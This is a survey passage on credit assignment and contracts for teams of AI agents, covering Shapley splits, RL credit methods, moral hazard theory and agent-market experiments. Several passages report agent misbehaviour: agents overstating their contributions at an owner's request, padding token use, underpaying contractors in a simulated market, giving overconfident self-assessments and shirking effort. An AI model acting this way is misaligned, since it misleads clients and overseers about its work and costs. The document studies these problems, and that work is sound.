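SLIC needs a scorer who can see the whole trace and whom every owner trusts. In Shapley-Coop (Hua et al., 2025), the system in which one agent pays another to pull a lever, the agents estimate their contributions themselves and bargain over them. The process has two stages.

During the task, each agent announces what it intends to do. It estimates roughly what the whole team could earn by cooperating, and judges whether its own action would help or harm the others. An agent whose action would help them asks for payment, and one whose action would harm them offers compensation. The others accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, and give their reasons. At this stage the agents settle whether anyone should pay.

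After the task, the agents can see what everyone did and earned. Each calculates the team's total and its own leave-one-out contribution to it, and they negotiate a final redistribution.

In the lever game, agents without negotiation always failed, and those with ordinary negotiation cooperated only occasionally. The first stage alone produced cooperation, but the first agent to reach an agreement could take more than its share, a problem the second stage corrected.

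A second game was closer to a real team's problem because the most useful work earned few points. Four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned only half a point. Agents using ordinary negotiation mostly attacked and left too little protection. Those using the full system took turns drawing the attacks, and the team performed better. The final stage also corrected the reward for protective work. With the first stage alone, the hero who drew most of the attacks received about 5% to 6% too little at the two easier levels.

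The third test was a simulated software company, ChatDev, in which agents with job titles built a body-mass calculator and a painting program. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a benchmark range based on its lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the twelve rewards fell inside the range. For the calculator, the chief technology officer received 25% against a range of 5% to 12%, and the programmer received 25% against a range of 31% to 47%. Hua and colleagues call the overall result strong alignment, which seems overstated given how wide the ranges are. At one point they also describe the rewards as assigned by humans, so it is unclear how much of the split the agents negotiated.

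The evidence from the games that the system helps agents cooperate is stronger than the evidence from the software test that it measures contributions. Both the games and the test relied on agents reporting their estimates honestly. If an owner told an agent to overstate its contribution, the agent would argue for a larger share, and the protocol has no independent check on that argument.

### Contribution scores as training signals

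A developer who owns all the agents has no fee to divide among them and instead uses contribution scores to train them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score. The simplest method is to give every agent the team's score, but this reinforces the actions of an agent that did nothing useful as much as those of the agent that solved the problem.

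Researchers worked on this long before language models, mostly with simulated games and control problems. In 2001 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards, which compare the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

G is the team's result, z is what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ is what the others did, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. If the default is to do nothing, Dᵢ is the leave-one-out contribution. These contributions can add up to more than the client's fee, but this doesn't matter in training because nobody has to fund a training signal.

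COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the single default with an average over everything the agent might have done. It uses a critic, a model that learns to predict the team's result. If Q(s, u) is the predicted result when the agents take the joint action u in situation s, agent i's score is

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′)).

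The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, runs over every action u′ open to agent i. Here u₋ᵢ is what the other agents did, and πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses u′ given what it has seen. For example, suppose D chooses between two data sources with equal probability, and the critic predicts a report worth 90 with the first source and 60 with the second. The baseline is 75, so D scores +15 for choosing the first source and −15 for the second.

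The sum requires a list of possible actions, but a language model's action is a whole message, and nobody can list every message it might have written. Researchers have therefore gone back to removing agents or have tried a small sample of alternative messages.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated an agent's contribution by removing it. They trained pairs of agents on mathematics problems, with a Thinker that wrote out some reasoning and a Solver that used it to answer. The Thinker's credit was the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. They couldn't measure the Solver's contribution this way, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score, so they trained it on a mixture of the pair's score and its own.

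The method raised accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main experiment, compared with giving both agents the same score. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On one, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.5% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also used extra computation to score the Solver alone, which may account for part of the gain.

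#### SHARP

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy), from February 2026, applies the same idea to larger teams. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner splits a question into subtasks and hands them to workers that search the web or run code. A single model plays every role under different instructions. Each agent's reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 × (team's answer) + 0.9 × (marginal credit) + 0.1 × (tool use).

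- The team's answer counts 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and every agent gets the same number.
- A worker's marginal credit is the team's score minus its score with that worker's contribution masked. It is 1 if the answer is right only with the worker, −1 if it is right only without the worker, and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as 0.
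- The tool-use part measures how many of the agent's tool calls were valid.

Suppose a team of two workers answers correctly and all their tool calls are valid. Masking the first worker makes the answer wrong, and masking the second changes nothing. The first worker's reward is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, and the second's is 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.0. The training procedure runs each question eight times and compares each agent's reward with that agent's average across the runs, so agents are compared only within the same role.

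SHARP's formula masks only one worker at a time, although *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the method as attribution over sampled coalitions. SHARP therefore does not compute Shapley values, despite its name. Like any leave-one-out measure, it gives no marginal credit to either of two workers that find the same essential fact.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,975 MuSiQue questions, each of which requires several linked facts to answer. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks it had not trained on: GAIA-text (general assistant tasks), WebWalkerQA (finding information across web pages) and FRAMES (combining retrieved facts).

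| System | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper reports average gains of 23.66% over single-agent systems and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These are relative gains over the average of several baselines, some of them untrained, and equal about 6.2 and 4.0 percentage points. The comparison with MATPO is more informative, because MATPO also trains a planner and workers but gives them all the same reward. SHARP beats MATPO by 1.75 points on average and by 3.76 points on MuSiQue, which is seven or eight more correct answers on 200 questions.

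Most of the MuSiQue gain depended on crediting both roles. Giving marginal credit to the planner alone raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and giving it to the workers alone raised the score to 48.00. The extra runs roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

Even after training, only 13% of calls to workers turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The rest did not change whether the answer was right, although some of those workers may have served as backups for each other.

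Two of the paper's examples show how much these labels depend on the answer key. In the first, a worker found the correct percentage for a historical population, 92%. With the worker's reply masked, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker clearly earned its credit. The second question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly replied that formal parties did not exist yet. With that reply masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", and the paper lists the worker as harmful. A team trained on such labels learns to match the answer key even where it is wrong.

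#### Crediting a message instead of an agent

Removing an agent measures the value of having it on the team, which is what owners want to know when they divide a fee. But a developer training D already knows that D will be on the team, and wants to know whether the message D sent was better than others it could have sent.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that the two measurements differ. When later agents read the removed agent's message, removal shifts the estimated credit of every message the agent might have sent by the same amount, and further runs do not reduce the shift. The ranking of those messages stays the same, but comparisons between agents can be wrong because the shift varies by agent.

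Their method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message and has the agent write several alternatives. It inserts each one in turn and lets the rest of the team finish the job a few times. With equal numbers of runs, the credit for message j is

Aⱼ = (average result after message j) − (average result after the other alternatives).

D might write two alternative summaries of its data. If the finished reports are worth 90 on average after the first summary and 70 after the second, the first summary gets +20 and the second −20. This is close to COMA's comparison, but it uses real runs instead of the critic's predictions and a sample of messages instead of the full list.

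The real runs made a large difference. In a team of two, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four runs each, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on sixteen fresh runs. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. A two-agent team trained on mathematics with C3 then reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run got the same score and 69.3% with a critic.

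Message-level credit was much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. Agreement was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only read the problem, and its choice of words hardly affected the final answer, so its messages differed too little in effect to rank well. Estimates might be more reliable for an early agent whose message matters more, but these results give no reason to expect reliable message-level credit at the start of a long chain.

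C3 also requires the trace to record everything that affects the rest of the job, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. If D consults a private database that changes between runs, the guarantee fails. A single owner can usually keep records this complete, but separate firms usually can't if they hide their agents' workings from one another.

#### Separate signals for success and failure

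All these methods use the same calculation whether the job succeeds or fails. Yang and colleagues, whose 2025 proposal replays the trace to estimate Shapley values, argue that failures need a different calculation. If the team's score is 0, the shares must add up to 0, so they are little help in identifying which agent made the mistake.

For a successful job, they start with each agent's Shapley value φᵢ and divide it among the agent's messages. A judge, which can be another language model, labels each message +1 if it furthers the agent's overall effect on the job, −1 if it works against that effect, and 0 if it does neither. Message t then gets

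φᵢ × [1/kᵢ + λ(sₜ − s̄)],

where kᵢ is the number of messages the agent sent, sₜ is the label, s̄ is the agent's average label, and λ, which is at most ½, sets how much the labels matter. Suppose D has a share of 19 and sent two messages, one labelled +1 and the other 0. With λ at ½, the first gets 14.25 and the second 4.75. The amounts always add up to the agent's share, so an agent cannot earn more by sending more messages.

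For a failed job, the proposal is to find the first message that put the team off course. A judge reads the trace up to some point and decides whether the job could still succeed. Each check halves the stretch left to search, so 16 messages take about four checks. The developer then pairs the faulty message with a better one and trains the agent to prefer the latter. Later attempts to repair the damage can still get a positive label, so an agent that noticed D's wrong figure and questioned it would not share D's penalty.

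The paper leaves testing of its proposal to future work. The halving search works only if a job that has gone off course stays off course, but later agents are also supposed to repair mistakes. If A corrects an early error and L then makes a new one, a check in the middle of the trace may find the job on course, and the search will then miss the first error and identify only L's.

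## Paying agents whose effort cannot be observed

A developer can retrain an agent it owns, but a client that hires another firm's agent can do little except change the payment. The other firm decides how much computing to spend on the job, and the client sees the finished report but not the sources that D never checked. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Effort is costly and hidden, so whoever supplies it has an incentive to supply too little. The problem is harder to solve in a team, because a disappointing report does not show who did too little.

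### A monitor who keeps the remainder

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in 1972 in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can count the cargo they load in a day, but no one can tell from the total how much each man contributed. This is team production, joint work in which the total output is visible but each member's effort is not. A man who lifts harder does all the extra work himself but gets only part of the benefit, so both men have a reason to free-ride, contributing little while sharing in what the other produces.

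Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the team, sets each member's pay and can replace members. The monitor could shirk too, so they let the monitor keep whatever is left after the others receive their agreed pay. Preventing shirking then raises the monitor's own income. They used this to explain why firms have owners who supervise the work and keep the profit.

The arrangement works only if the monitor can judge effort by watching. Alchian and Demsetz thought this was much easier with dock workers than with a lawyer preparing a case. An agent writing a market analysis is more like the lawyer, so its effort is harder to judge this way.

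### Why sharing everything weakens effort

Ten years later, Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studied teams in which nobody can observe effort. It starts from a loss that a small example can show. Three agents each choose an effort e, which costs them e²/2, and output is the sum of the three efforts. Extra effort always adds 1 to output per unit, and its marginal cost is e, so the surplus (output minus costs) is largest when each agent chooses e = 1. Output is then 3, costs are 3 × ½, and the surplus is 3/2.

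If the agents share output equally, an agent that works a little harder bears the whole cost of the extra effort but keeps only a third of what it adds, so it stops at e = 1/3. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 3 × 1/18 = 1/6, and the surplus is 5/6. Under any fixed split, an agent with share s stops at e = s, and equal shares give the highest total surplus. The loss grows with the size of the team. Ten agents with equal shares produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

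Holmström proved that more complicated rules, including bonuses and thresholds, cannot fully solve this if they set each agent's pay from total output alone and always pay out exactly that output. Under any such rule, efficient effort is not an equilibrium, because at least one agent gains by working less while the others keep up their effort. The theorem assumes that efficiency requires some effort from everyone and that output rises smoothly with effort.

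A short argument covers pay rules without sudden jumps. An agent will supply the efficient effort only if it keeps all of any extra output it produces, and three agents cannot each keep all of the same extra unit. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) calls this a "fake proof" because a contract could include a sudden drop in pay. The full proof, given below with the numbers from the example, covers such contracts.

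1. Suppose some rule keeps all three agents at e = 1, with an output of 3. Any one of them could cut its effort to 0.9, which would lower output to 2.9 and save that agent 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095.
2. An output of 2.9 looks the same whichever agent slacked, so the rule has to deter all three. Each agent's pay must be at least 0.095 lower at 2.9 than at 3.
3. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 0.285.
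4. Because the rule pays out exactly the output, total pay falls by only 0.1. At least one agent gains by slacking.

In general, when an agent reduces output by a small amount ε by slacking, it saves nearly ε, because at the efficient level the last unit of effort costs as much as it produces. Deterring all n agents requires cutting total pay by nearly nε, but total pay can fall by only ε.

### An outsider who keeps the penalty

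Holmström's remedy is to stop paying the agents everything they produce. In the example, a contract could pay each agent 0.9 if output reaches 3 and nothing if it falls short, with an outsider keeping the rest. An agent that expects the others to work gains 0.4 by working too (0.9 minus a cost of 0.5), and would lose the whole 0.9 by slacking even slightly. Efficient effort is now an equilibrium, but so is doing nothing, because an agent that expects no effort from the others cannot profitably reach the target alone.

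Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, the outsider can ignore how anyone works. It only has to take the money when the team falls short, so it profits from failure. It could pay one agent 1 to work slightly less. Output would fall to 2.9, nobody would earn the 0.9, and the outsider would keep 1.9 after the payment instead of 0.3. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984.

Agents can also lose their pay through bad luck. If a database outage lowers output to 2.9, three agents that did everything right receive nothing. A less severe contract would pay each agent the team's entire output minus 2. Each agent then keeps the full value of its extra effort and chooses e = 1, and an outage that lowers output by 0.1 costs it only 0.1. But if output falls to 1, each agent owes the outsider 1, so its owner needs enough money to cover such losses. The outsider also gains when output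 falls, as before.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when agents are risk-averse, that is, willing to accept a lower average income for a steadier one. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low. The spared agent can collect the others' fines, so no money has to leave the team. This contract achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other that pays the team's whole income to its members. However, the threat works because agents dislike risk, and a firm whose AI agents do thousands of small jobs has little to fear from one bad result.

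Agents that expect to work together again can also rely on informal promises of bonuses. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) shows that this can produce efficient effort when members have private information about how the work turns into output. Some members hold shares in the output and pay their colleagues bonuses in proportion to those shares. When the private information is about the cost of effort, full efficiency again requires an outsider to take money out of the team. The second case probably applies to firms that run AI agents, since few of them tell competitors what their computing costs.

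### When a Shapley split escapes the theorem

Holmström's theorem covers any rule that sets everyone's pay from the total output alone. A Shapley split can be such a rule. Suppose the owners in the market report example calculate their shares once, from the coalition values they expect, and agree to divide whatever the client pays in the proportions 58 : 19 : 13. The theorem then applies in full, and D's owner keeps about 21% of any value that extra effort adds.

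If the owners instead measure each agent's contribution on the job and base the shares on those measurements, the theorem no longer applies. In the example with three efforts, each agent's measured contribution is its own effort, which is also its Shapley value. Each agent keeps everything it adds, so it chooses e = 1, and the payments still add up to the total output.

Even when the theorem does not apply, agents may not put in enough effort. If they depend on each other, an accurately measured Shapley share can still be less than the work costs, as with D's data earlier. Any measurement errors also carry over into the shares.

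A client may not need to measure each agent separately if it can measure the deliverable in several ways. *Joint Production in Teams* gives the condition under which a rule can almost always pay out everything, never make an agent pay in, and still produce efficient effort:

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / (n − 1) < m,

where aᵢ is the number of separate effort choices agent i makes and m is the number of separate measures of output. Three agents with one choice each give 3/2, so two measures are enough. For instance, a client might score the accuracy of the figures and the quality of the forecast, and the pattern of scores would help separate D's slacking from A's. If each agent decides both how many sources to read and how carefully to read them, the left side becomes 3 and the client needs four measures. An AI agent makes many such choices on a single job.

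### The smallest share that produces effort

More recent work by computer scientists gives up on paying out everything. The client keeps part of the value and looks for the contract that leaves it with the most. Dütting and co-authors study this problem in *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022). Each agent either works, at a cost of cᵢ, or does nothing, and f(S) is the probability that the project succeeds when the agents in S work. The client sees only whether it succeeded and pays agent i a share αᵢ of the value of a success. The smallest share that makes work worthwhile is the agent's cost divided by its effect on the chance of success:

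αᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S∖{i})].

The denominator is a leave-one-out contribution. Dütting and co-authors prove that, for a team with no redundant members, no more elaborate contract can get the same team to work and leave the client better off. As *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) also notes, a team cannot be profitable if it includes an agent whose costly effort doesn't affect the outcome. An agent that only backs up another has a denominator of zero, so no share would get it to put in effort.

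The formula also works when f(S) is the value of a report and each agent receives a share of that value. Suppose D's work costs 25, A's costs 10 and L's costs 9, and the client sees only how good the report is.

| Agents at work | Value | Surplus after costs | Shares needed | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 30 | 21 | 30% | 21 |
| L and A | 48 | 29 | 74% | 12.3 |
| L and D | 60 | 26 | 98% | 1 |
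| L, D and A | 90 | 46 | 103% | −2.6 |

In the full team, D needs 25/42 of the report's value, or about 60%. The share is so large because D's owner collects it even if D does nothing. L and A would still produce a report worth 48, and D's owner would receive about 29 of that. A needs a third of the value and L a tenth, so the three shares add up to more than 100%.

The client does best by hiring L alone, although the full team would produce more than twice the surplus. If the client could see effort, it could pay the three agents' costs of 44 and keep 46. Seeing effort is therefore worth up to 25 to the client, which is a rough limit on what it should spend on monitoring.

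It is easy to check every team when there are three agents, but the number of teams soon becomes too large as agents are added, and each new agent changes the shares that the others need. Dütting and co-authors give a fast algorithm that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible profit when an agent adds less to a larger team. It needs only the success probabilities of particular teams. They extend the guarantee to a wider class of projects, XOS, if the algorithm can also find out which team would be best at given prices. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) reports that no efficient algorithm with this information can get arbitrarily close to the best profit for all XOS projects. The market report is outside both classes because good data and good analysis make each other more useful.

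*Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (2026) considers agents that arrive one at a time. When each agent has a small effect, its rule is to hire any agent that raises the chance of success by more than a threshold set in advance. The client also has to stop hiring before a newcomer makes an earlier agent redundant, because the earlier agent would then stop working.

### Shares that agents would not want to swap

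The cheapest contract may pay the most useful agent the least. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example in which success is worth 1 and working costs each of two agents 0.05. Agent 1's work raises the chance of success by 0.5, and agent 2's raises it by 0.25. The smallest shares that make them work are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for agent 1 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for agent 2. If both work, the project succeeds 75% of the time, so after costs agent 1 expects 0.025 and agent 2 expects 0.1. Agent 1 expects a quarter of what agent 2 does despite contributing twice as much, because an agent with less influence on the result needs a larger share to make its effort worthwhile.

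Chen, Castiglioni and Li call a contract fair if no agent would gain by swapping shares with another, once everyone has reconsidered whether to work. The contract above fails this test. If the two agents swapped shares, agent 2 would stop working because its share would be only 0.1, but agent 1's expected payoff would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05, double what it was before.

They prove that when agents add less to larger teams, the client's best fair contract has a minimum share. Each working agent gets that minimum or the smallest share that makes it work, whichever is higher. If contributions simply add up, the minimum is the largest value in the team of

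(cᵢ / fᵢ) × (1 − fᵢ / f(S)),

where fᵢ is what agent i contributes. In the example this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.25/0.75) = 0.133. Agent 1's share rises to 0.133, agent 2 keeps 0.2, and the client's expected profit falls from 0.525 to 0.5. Agent 1 now expects 0.05, so it no longer gains from a swap. It still earns only half as much as agent 2, which many people would not call fair.

Giving both agents 0.2 would also pass the test, but it would leave the client with only 0.45. Across all projects of this kind, the client earns at most about 1.445 times as much from the best fair contract as from the best contract with equal shares. Finding the exact best fair contract is NP-hard even when contributions add up, so no known method is fast for every large team. When contributions do add up, though, a fast method can get as close to the best as the client likes. For the wider class with diminishing contributions,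 the paper's algorithm guarantees at least 24.9% of the best fair profit.

### Whose effort and whose money

All these models assume that whoever chooses the effort also bears its cost and receives the pay. With AI agents, effort means computing: how many tokens an agent writes, how often it checks the result and which AI model does the work. The agent's owner, or the company that provides the model, usually pays for the computing and receives the fee. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) therefore treats an agent as if it were maximising its provider's profit, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider.

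As preliminary evidence, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model began deciding how long to think, and its default effort was set to a middle level. The aim was to save tokens and time, and they point out that using fewer tokens also raised the provider's profit. The case shows that a provider can adjust effort for all its clients at once, but not that the model itself responds to money.

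Hadfield and Koh are more cautious about treating agents as textbook economic actors. A developer cannot write a training reward that covers every situation, much as two firms cannot write a contract that does, so nobody can be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. Experiments are needed to find out whether models put in less effort when others share the reward. Contract designers need not wait for the results if the contract gives the agent's owner a reason to choose a better model, allow more computing and test the agent before deploying it.

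### Paying by the token or by the result

Clients now mostly pay for AI by the token or by subscription. A supplier that charges by the token earns more when its agent writes more. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) warns that padding will be harder to spot in agents than in chatbots, because much of an agent's work happens in files and tools that the client never sees. Under a subscription, by contrast, every token the supplier saves is profit, and quality may suffer.

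Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend paying for results. They cite Amazon's 2026 guidance on agents, which suggests paying a recruitment agent one amount for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire. This is simple when results are easy to count, but judging a written report can take nearly as much work as producing it.

A client can save money by inspecting only some of the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a supplier secretly chooses among three language models and the client wants the best one. The client can see the length of an answer for free, and can pay to compare it with a stronger model's answer. In the best contract, the client pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. The client inspects every short answer and pays 47 cents for each one that compares well. This contract left the client 14% better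 off than the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone.

Saig and colleagues calculated this from existing data on how the three models answer, and assumed that the supplier could change only the model. A real supplier could also tell a cheap model to write longer answers, so the client would do better to base its decision to inspect on something harder to fake than length.

Paying for results also moves risk to the supplier, which has to know its chance of success to set a price. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their success and token use on 93 software repairs. The models' average predicted success rates ranged from 61% to 93%, but their actual success rates were all between 75% and 81%. They were even worse at predicting token use, which they underestimated. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, predicted about 1,800 tokens per repair and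 used about 56,000.

Fradkin and Krishnan turned these predictions into bids with the formula

bid = [token cost + penalty × (1 − p)] / p,

where p is the stated chance of success and the penalty for failure is 2 dollars. If a repair costs 10 cents in tokens, an agent that succeeds 81% of the time needs about 59 cents to break even. An agent that believes its chance is 93% will bid about 26 cents. In simulated auctions the overconfident Gemini model won 85% of the time, while the underconfident GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both had solved 80.6% of the repairs. A short summary of each model's record made its predictions better but hardly changed the profits.

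In a live test on 50 repairs, a market of six models solved 29, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24. But a rerun of the market solved 23, and a setup in which a single model assigned the work solved 27. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that any advantage came mainly from having several different models, not from the bidding. Newer models have replaced these six and may estimate their own abilities more accurately, but a client would still be wise to check an agent's record before accepting its price.

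### Escrow, reputation and underpaid contractors

Fradkin and Krishnan expect markets for agents to need escrow and reputation systems. In escrow, a third party holds the client's money until the work meets agreed conditions. This protects the supplier from a client that cannot or will not pay, but someone still has to decide whether the work is good enough.

A supplier has a reason to work carefully if a bad reputation would lose it later jobs. Suppose D's owner can save 20 by skipping checks and would earn 5 on each later job. If clients always find out and never return, skipping checks loses money for an owner that expects more than four later jobs. If clients find out only half the time, the owner must expect more than eight for skipping to lose money. An owner that can open a new account under another name loses much less, so reputation works only if clients can connect an agent's accounts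 or are wary of newcomers.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested how such a market might work by simulating an economy of 25 agents, five from each of five model families, with five different skills. The agents traded 234 kinds of task in data work, document editing and programming.

1. Every agent received tasks that it could not do itself and posted them for others.
2. Other agents submitted secret bids with a price and a plan, and the poster chose one.
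3. The winning contractor chose a model and a level of reasoning effort for the work and paid for the computing.
4. The poster inspected the result without seeing its true score. It had to pay at least half the winning bid and could decide whether to pay the rest.

The market recorded how much of the agreed price each agent paid and received. Every six rounds, it removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Liu and colleagues ran the 24-round market ten times. Each contract covered ten similar units of work, because single-task contracts did not earn enough to cover the computing spent on bidding, choosing and evaluating.

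The market produced better work than agents doing their own tasks, and 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task. But contractors received less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of adequate work (work that scored at least half marks). Posters recognised excellent work and obvious failures but were poor at judging anything in between. For work that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

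Some of this underpayment may have been deliberate. The poster kept whatever it withheld, so it gained from finding fault, much like the outsider in Holmström's remedy. Sending the disputed half to a third party would remove that gain, but it would not help posters judge the work more accurately.

Reputation seems to have helped. Agents formed repeated trading partnerships far more often than chance would predict. Those that paid contractors a larger share of the agreed price also tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44), but this does not prove that fair payment made them richer, because wealthy agents can more easily afford to pay in full.

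Other changes helped little or did harm. Telling agents to be honest did not consistently reduce payment problems. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, they traded mostly within their own family, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Replacing agents six times as fast made both worse. An agent that may soon be replaced has less reason to protect its reputation, which could explain part of that result, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

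### The lead agent as monitor

L is in many ways the monitor that Alchian and Demsetz described. Its owner collects the client's 90, pays the subcontractors and keeps the rest, so the owner gains when L catches poor work. If L could tell good data from bad, it could offer D 26 and A 11, spend 9 on its own work and keep 44. The full team would then take the job, which the client could not profitably organise by paying shares.

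L cannot watch D work if D's owner keeps its methods private, but it can test what D delivers. Suppose L offers 40 for data that cost 25 to produce properly. A test always reveals when D has done no work, and L then pays nothing. D's owner earns 15 if D does the job. If D does no work, its owner earns 40 when L doesn't test and nothing when it does. L must test at least 62.5% of deliveries to make skipping the work no more profitable than doing it. At a price of 50, testing half is enough. L's owner can choose whichever costs less, more tests or a higher price.

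L's stake in the remainder also gives D's owner the main reason to distrust L. L's owner keeps whatever L withholds from D, as the posters in Diagon did, and L may have introduced the error when it merged the parts. D's owner would have good reason to insist that a third party run a test agreed in advance, such as checking twenty randomly chosen figures against their sources.

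## Free-riding measured in teams of language models

Testing D's deliveries gives its owner a reason to supply good data, but not to do work that mostly benefits others. Suppose D suspects that a figure in A's analysis is wrong. Checking it would cost D's owner 5 and add 12 to the value of the report. If the owners split the client's payment in the fixed proportions 58 : 19 : 13, D's owner gets only about 2.5 of that 12, and so would lose money on a check that is worthwhile for the team. Holmström's theorem predicts that too little of this work will be done if agents do what pays them best.

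Experiments on language models have found three causes of low contribution. Some models respond to payoffs and do less when others get the benefit. Some do little because of a flaw in their training. Others find the right answer but then defer to peers who are wrong. Larger rewards address only the first cause. The client may not notice any of these problems because it sees only the finished work.

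### A warning that costs the sender

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's problem into a three-stage text game, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each agent has a case with several options of known value, one of which is unsafe. An agent cannot find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can pay to find out about another agent's.

1. Query: each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, which earns 0.35, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 to learn another agent's unsafe option.
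2. Warning: an agent that queried can post an anonymous warning on a board that everyone reads.
3. Decision: each agent chooses an option in its own case. It earns 0.15 for picking the most valuable safe one, and every agent earns another 0.50 if they all do so.

These are the payoffs to one agent in a team of two, assuming an agent chooses correctly only if it is warned.

| | The other agent queries | The other agent answers its own question |
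|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query, but an agent that queries alone loses money. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if the other agent is more than 90% likely to query too. If a query costs more than 0.15, an agent does better by answering its own question whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both queried, as long as a query costs less than 0.30.

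An agent may thus refuse to query because it doubts its partner. To remove that doubt, Malenfant also ran a controlled version in which a script plays the partner and always cooperates. The model's query then guarantees team success, and answering its own question rules it out. Team success is worth 1 to the two agents together, and the model receives a share α of it. If a query costs k, the model earns 0.15 + α − k by querying and 0.15 + 0.35 by answering its own question. Querying pays when

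α > 0.35 + k.

For example, when a query has a cost of 0.10, the model should switch to querying once its share passes 45%. The highest cost in the experiment was 0.40, so the model never lost more than 0.75 by querying, including the lost reward, and the team always gained 1.

### Where the models switched

Five models each made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of share and cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted share, with mean errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 queried more than half the time at every combination, so they had no switching point to measure. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model queried when its share was 0.05 below the predicted switching point, exactly at it, and 0.05 above it.

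| Model | Just below | On the boundary | Just above | All unprofitable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |

The small error for Opus is somewhat misleading because it reflects only the switch near the boundary. When querying would cost Opus more, it often queried anyway.

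The models that queried at a loss had not miscalculated. When asked separately which action had the higher payoff, four of the five were always right and Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time. In a typical explanation, Fable 5 noted that answering its own question had a payoff 0.05 higher and added, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Malenfant considers such explanations consistent with a policy of putting safety first, but not proof of what caused the choice.

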